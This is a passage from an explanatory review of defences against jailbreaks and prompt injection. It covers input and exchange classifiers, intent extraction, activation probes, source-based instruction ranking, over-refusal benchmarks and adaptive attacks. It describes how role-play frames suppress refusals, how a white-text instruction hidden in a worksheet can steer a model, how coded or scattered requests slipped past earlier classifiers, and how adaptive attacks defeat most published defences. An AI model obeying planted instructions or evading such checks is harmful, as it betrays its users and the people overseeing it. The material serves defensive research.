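None of these studies reports a result for a search engine or terminal persona. The roles in the safety-relay study were human professionals, such as an analyst, and the jailbreaks in the Assistant Axis tests used personas chosen for their willingness to cause harm. A search engine persona has no such motives and may not move the model far from its default character. In Lu and colleagues' tests, some of the roles closest to the assistant involved working with text, such as interpreter, synthesizer and summarizer. Requests for explanations and bounded tasks, which resemble search queries, also kept models near the assistant.

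If a search-engine role lies close to the assistant persona in the model's activations, activation capping would have little to correct. The role might still affect an answer by implying a scene and a layout, which produced most of the effect in the safety-relay study. But that study gave explicit instructions after the request, whereas the pupil asks for a page of search results in a few words, so it is a guess that the effect would be similar.

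Researchers could test this on an open model without any harmful requests. They could give the model the search-engine role, ask for the maximum dose of paracetamol and other facts from medicine leaflets, and measure where the answers lie on the Assistant Axis. To test whether the role weakens the contrast between harmful and benign requests, they would need matched pairs like those of Chowdhury and colleagues.

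Closed models are harder to study because outsiders can't read or edit their hidden states. Some frames removed every refusal from Qwen3, but none did so in Franco's tests, where a fixed role-play template succeeded against the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 at most 1.0% of the time. Perhaps training has tied harmfulness to refusal more firmly in closed models, or perhaps role-play weakens them in the same way but other safeguards compensate. The companies could find out by running these measurements on their own models. *The Assistant Axis* has three Anthropic employees among its five authors, but it tests only open models from other companies.

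## Detecting instructions hidden in the context of a request

In the open models researchers have examined, the framing around a request can stop a model from refusing it, even though the model's hidden states at the request still represent it as harmful. Companies therefore add separate checks, which must address two different problems.

Suppose the pupil uploads a biology worksheet from a website together with the search-engine message. Someone has added an instruction to the worksheet, in white text, for any AI model to recommend a certain revision guide. The pupil wrote the search-engine role around their own question, and it can hide what the question is about. The instruction in the worksheet is a prompt injection, which someone else wrote and the pupil probably can't see.

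To deal with the frame, a detector has to work out what the user wants. To deal with the worksheet, it has to notice that a document contains a command to the model, even if the command is harmless. Recommending a revision guide would be perfectly acceptable if the pupil had asked for it. The main methods are:

| Method | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
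| Input classifier | A message or document | How much the text resembles its training examples | A score | Either, depending on the examples |
| Classifier told about attack types | A message and descriptions of known attacks | Whether the message fits a description | A verdict | Mainly the user's frame |
| Extraction | The whole message | What the user wants | A bare request to score | The user's frame |
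| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | Whether the two together contain prohibited content | A score that changes as the answer grows | Harmful answers, whatever the frame |
| Probe | The model's hidden states | A weighted sum of their numbers | A score | Either, depending on the examples |
| Conversation check | All the messages so far | What the user is trying to achieve | A verdict | A request spread over several messages |
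| Ranking by source | The context, with a source label on each part | Which instruction has more authority | The model's own answer | Planted instructions |

A check can cover the whole context of a request without looking for instructions planted in it. Anthropic's classifiers for its Fable models cover the whole context, but the fallback rules concern subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, not revision guides.

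### Scoring the request by itself

Many jailbreak studies test a model without the filters that a finished product would have. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) disguised 417 harmful requests with ten kinds of jailbreak and used filters to check both the prompts and the answers. Nearly every kind of jailbreak could be detected by at least one filter, so studies of models without filters may have overstated how well these attacks work in practice.

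A service usually runs one or two filters, and how many jailbreaks got through depended heavily on which filters were used. In attacks on the small model Llama-3.1-8B that used nested fictional scenes, 29% of attempts got past the filter InjecGuard at both stages, 25% got past OpenAI's moderation service, 12% got past Llama Guard and none got past PromptGuard. A filter can catch everything by flagging too much, so PromptGuard's result isn't necessarily a good sign. Xin and colleagues concluded that the filters still needed a better balance between missed attacks and false positives.

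Long role-play prompts can be especially hard to classify. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier of this kind and reports that several of the harmful prompts the classifier missed were inside elaborate stories or personas. The length of the story seems to have diluted the signs of harm, much as extra words lower the share of dose words in the homework example.

Telling a classifier what jailbreaks look like may help it detect them. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations from their classroom exercise and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts. When they added their taxonomy of techniques to its instructions, it recognised 78.0%, detecting 13 attempts it had previously missed but missing 2 it had previously detected. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

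All 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, however, so a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how many harmless role-play prompts GPT-5 would have flagged when given the taxonomy. GPT-5 was also poor at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, it identified on average 26% of the technique families that had worked in a conversation, up from 22% without it.

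*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, then stores example prompts and summaries of the attack strategies. It first compares each incoming message with the most similar stored prompts. If none is close enough, a language model checks the message against the summaries. The system then compares the answer to the message with stored answers to known jailbreaks. If this comparison catches an attack that the earlier checks missed, the system adds the prompt to its store.

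In a test of tools protecting ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safeguards, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of the jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4 and 39.6% for OpenAI's moderation service. GuardrailAgent caught every use of two well-known persona templates, while Llama Guard 4 caught 49.0% of one and 64.8% of the other. When GuardrailAgent started with an empty store, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreaks.

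The perfect scores on famous templates mostly show that memorizing those templates helps a system detect them. Memorizing them can also cause false positives. A system that took its examples from lists like the one in *BADROBOT*, which includes the Linux terminal prompt, might flag programmers who use that prompt to practise commands.

### Recovering the bare request

Extraction is meant to remove the frame before the router scores the request. In the homework service, a program could turn the search-engine message back into "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" The router would then score that question at 0.73 again instead of 0.02. The careful model would answer, and the company wouldn't have to retrain the router or change its threshold.

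*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the protected model itself to extract the user's goal. The model states the goal in one sentence, ignoring background stories and formatting. For prompts longer than 500 tokens, the system splits the text and extracts a goal from each part. It then puts a short phrase in front of each goal and sends the combined text to the model as a new request. The researchers choose this phrase beforehand by testing which one makes the model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. If the model refuses any of the new requests, the system refuses the original message. Otherwise, the model answers the original message.

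On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, SAID lowered the average harmfulness of answers to six kinds of jailbreak from 4.34 to 1.05, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a jailbreak with nested role-play scenes, the score fell from 3.68 to 1.00. The same jailbreak still scored 1.94 with SAID on Guanaco, another older model. SAID increased the time per generated token by 4% to 34%, depending on the model, and slightly lowered the quality of ordinary answers on most models. The method depends on the model refusing the plain version of a harmful request, so it can't help when the model would answer the plain version too.

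Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained a separate classifier to write down the user's intent before giving a verdict. They started from 1,275 difficult prompts for which people had described the intent and judged whether it was harmful. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Their best version averaged 0.836 on five benchmarks, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4. It took about 25 milliseconds per prompt, while a simpler version scored 0.791 and took about 5 milliseconds, and either delay would be hard for a user to notice.

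### How extraction goes wrong

An extractor can report a prompt's cover story as its real intent. In Ferrao and colleagues' simpler version, most errors on two of the three test sets they examined were harmful prompts labelled safe, often because the extracted intent repeated the cover story. The improved versions corrected many of the errors, but about 30% remained in all of them.

People also find such prompts difficult to judge. Ferrao and colleagues picked prompts whose classifier results were uncertain. When two annotators judged the same prompt, their agreement on whether it was harmful was only 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shen and colleagues' readers agreed much more closely, but they judged a random sample.

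In the homework service, an extractor might take the search-engine message literally and report that the pupil wants a page of search results. The extractor's sentence contains no dose words and reads as a formatting task, so it would score below 0.01, lower than the original message.

An extractor can also remove too much. If the pupil mentions that the question is about a nine-year-old brother, a program that ignores background stories may return a question about the adult dose. *DoubtProbe* (2026) tries to avoid this by telling its extractor to keep every major part of the message, including constraints and unusual strings. The extractor must not guess at hidden motives or label anything as harmful, because other parts of the system judge the message. But the extractor is still a language model, and the text it reads may include an attacker's instructions aimed at it.

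Some prompts contain no hidden request for an extractor to find. When Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to fix some code, an accurate extractor would have returned that same request.

### Reading the answer together with the request

A useful answer has to contain what the user wanted, however the user frames the request. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the request. Its program, SENTINEL, runs at intervals while the model is writing. It compares short stretches of the prompt with short stretches of the unfinished answer, keeps those that are close in meaning, and drops much of the rest. It then measures how far the remaining text moves the model's hidden state along the refusal direction, and stops the answer if the average shift is above a threshold.

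On Vicuna-7B, the success rate of an attack that uses long, readable prompts fell from 84.7% to 2.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.5% to 2.1%. The researchers also attacked their own method with full access to the model, and no more than 6.7% of these attacks succeeded. Attacks that hid the request from SENTINEL often produced off-topic answers or gibberish, and the request became visible again when the answers stayed on topic.

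Anthropic has made a similar change to its safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier system in which one classifier checked requests and another checked answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that this system was vulnerable to attackers who scattered a request through harmless-looking text, or who had the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had seen the request (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

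The replacement, an exchange classifier, first checks the request. As the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each batch of text together with the request. This also helps with very short answers, such as a dose given alone, that mean little without the question.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing the system needs by checking every exchange with a small classifier and sending only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the company can set that stage's threshold low. In the final version, the first stage is a probe of the model's own hidden states.

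| System | Computing cost, compared with the first row | Serious jailbreaks found per 100,000 attempts | Refusals per 100,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 73 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 38 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.9 | 36 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 50 |

Human testers looked for a single jailbreak that would get a system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 serious jailbreaks of the first system and two, five and one of the other three, so the differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

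In about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. The refusals include correct ones, so false positives affected at most 0.05% of requests. This rate is very low, but the system covers only a few extremely dangerous subjects. The much wider safety margin around Fable 5 produces many more false positives by design.

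### Probes of the model's internal states

A separate classifier has to process the whole text again. A probe reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. For each token, it calculates the log-odds of harm as

z_probe = w · h + b,

where h is the list of numbers from the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The log-odds become a score in the same way as in the homework example, but they depend on thousands of features instead of two. To prevent a single odd token from triggering the probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the log-odds over several tokens.

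For a model like Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the system combined the two results:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives log-odds of 1 and the classifier −2, the total is −0.35, which corresponds to a score of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would continue.

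The probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. But its mistakes overlapped less with theirs, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The work on role-play suggests that it also matters which tokens a probe reads. In the small models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the contrast between harmful and benign requests was strong at the request and had mostly faded by the start of the answer. A probe that reads only the last tokens of a framed prompt might therefore miss harm that a probe reading every token would detect, although nobody appears to have tested this.

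A probe can also learn to detect something other than jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts become easy to tell apart in a model's early layers. However, the training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the style of prompts that enthusiasts post online, and the pupil's single polite sentence has little of that style.

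Damianakis and Psounis list similar detectors that look for planted instructions by examining a model's activations or attention. Such a detector could check for signs that text in the worksheet had diverted the model from the pupil's question.

### Checks over whole conversations

Some requests look harmless unless they are read with the earlier messages. GLiGuard classifies each prompt by itself, so it misses them. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an analyser that reads the full conversation, infers the user's intent and votes several times on whether it is malicious. If neither side leads by at least two votes, the analyser repeats the assessment with the competing explanations added to its input. Voting should make the verdict more reliable, but each vote requires another run of a language model.

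Classifiers can also become less accurate as a conversation continues. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested them on medical conversations in which an attacker kept pressing for unsafe advice. On single messages, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet missed fewer than 1% of the harmful ones, and one built on GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4%. By the fourth message, the accuracy of the classifier used for the defence had fallen to 48.5%. Safety tags based on its verdicts still reduced unsafe answers at that point from 78.8% to 26.6%. Apparently, a weak classifier can still help if the model treats its verdict as a warning and makes the final decision itself.

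### Ranking instructions by source

None of these checks needs to know who wrote a piece of text, but for the worksheet that is the most useful fact. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, and Damianakis and Psounis summarise its order together with those of other companies:

| Authority | Sources |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's fixed rules and safety training |
| Full | The provider's system prompt |
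| High | The developer's instructions and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and notes |
| None | Tool results, web pages, uploaded files, automatically saved memories and text quoted in a user's message |

The ranking is a summary rather than a standard, and companies differ on details such as where the model's own earlier replies rank. Under this ranking, the line in the worksheet has no authority, however firmly it is worded. The model may use the worksheet as information about biology but shouldn't obey that line.

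To enforce the ranking, some developers train models on examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. Others mark where trusted text begins and ends, or repeat the user's request after the document so that the model still follows it.

Source labels can't show whether the role in the search-engine message hides a dose question, because the pupil wrote the whole message. The role, the layout and the question about paracetamol all carry the same label and the same authority, and users are allowed to assign roles. A label can still stop the pupil's role from overriding the developer's instructions.

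Memory is a harder case because a user's own framing can return later as stored text. In Cisco Talos' logs, for example, a fraudster saved a false claim of permission to a model's memory. If the application labels the note as memory, the model shouldn't treat it as an instruction. But the note is mainly a false statement about the user, and the model can still believe it.

### Tests on harmless prompts

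A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, and researchers have built benchmarks of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest includes prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench consists of questions near the boundary between safe and harmful.

On XSTest, the classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts, and a successor in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4.0%. In *MultiTurnPSB*, the classifier built on Claude Sonnet flagged 16 of 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and the one built on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 45. *MultiTurnPSB* concludes that a medical service using the GPT classifier would wrongly flag nearly half of its patients' safe questions.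 That is probably too pessimistic, because patients don't usually write questions designed to confuse a classifier.

Results on OR-Bench vary even more. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.2% of 1,000 prompts, while two detectors that use a model's internal signals flagged 0.2% and none. Llama Guard also stopped more of the attacks. With SENTINEL running, between 21% and 34% of OR-Bench prompts ended in a refusal, depending on the model, but this includes the models' own refusals, which ranged from 2% to 16% without SENTINEL. Some older defences were much worse, and one raised refusals to 88%.

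Few studies test harmless role-play separately. *SelfGuard* (2026) does so for models that accept images as well as text. It uses 218 harmless prompts that assign a role, a style or other limits on the answer:

| Detector | Harmless role-play prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 6.9% |
| HiddenDetect, larger version | 8.7% |
| HiddenDetect, smaller version | 11.5% |
| JailDAM | 34.0% |

SelfGuard flagged 18.4% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, compared with 6.9% of harmless role-play prompts. But role-play is so common that even the lower rate would produce many false positives. In the invented service with 49,995 harmless persona requests, there would be about 3,400, compared with at most 60 harmful persona requests to catch.

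Chang and colleagues also included 100 role-play prompts among the 1,000 harmless prompts in their test of GuardrailAgent. The system's F1 score of 0.958 means it wrongly flagged at most a few per cent of the 1,000. But wrongly flagging one in ten of the role-play prompts would hardly change that score.

None of these tests reports a result for a search-engine role.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates above come from fixed sets of attacks, many of them older than the defence. Real attackers can study a defence and change their prompts until one works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences in this way. It used automated methods that repeatedly proposed a prompt, observed the result and improved it, as well as a competition with more than 500 human participants.

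Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. The table shows the results of automated attacks on some of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Problem it addresses | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Planted instructions | Over 95% |
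| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Planted instructions | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Planted instructions | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify the text | Planted instructions, in this test | Over 90% |
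| PIGuard | Classifies the text | Planted instructions | 71% |

The contrast with fixed attacks was greatest for defences that rely on the source of a text. Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Many of the attacks that defeated defences based on special training imitated higher-ranking instructions. Attacks that got past the classifiers often contained nothing obviously harmful, so a classifier could have caught them only by flagging many more ordinary documents.

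People did better than the automated methods. On a subset of the tasks, the human participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search.

The automated attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a classifier, they received its score after each attempt. Users of a commercial service normally see only whether it answered. Companies can also make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The high success rates therefore show that the defences can be beaten, but not how quickly an ordinary user would beat them.

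Defenders mainly respond by combining several checks. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both checks miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier made different mistakes, so each can catch attacks that the other misses.

Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker can search for a prompt that evades all the checks at once, and their attacks still worked when they combined several checks. Because an attacker who adapts doesn't choose prompts at random, multiplying the miss rates of two checks doesn't give the probability that a prompt evades both. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

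Cunningham and colleagues' system did much better against people who adapted to it than the defences Nasr and colleagues studied, but the two studies measured different things. Nasr and colleagues counted success on individual tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues looked for one method that worked on most of a set of questions about weapons. Their earlier two-stage system also resisted the paid testers, but experts outside that programme later used automated tools and substantial effort to find methods that worked on every question.

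Developers can also guard against planted instructions by limiting what the model can do after it reads untrusted text. The homework company could let the model answer questions about an uploaded worksheet but not open links or send messages while the worksheet is in its context. An injection that every detector missed could then do less damage. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest designs of this kind leave the model just as likely to confuse data with instructions. An instruction hidden in the worksheet could still get the model to recommend the revision guide, because the model can do that just by writing an answer.
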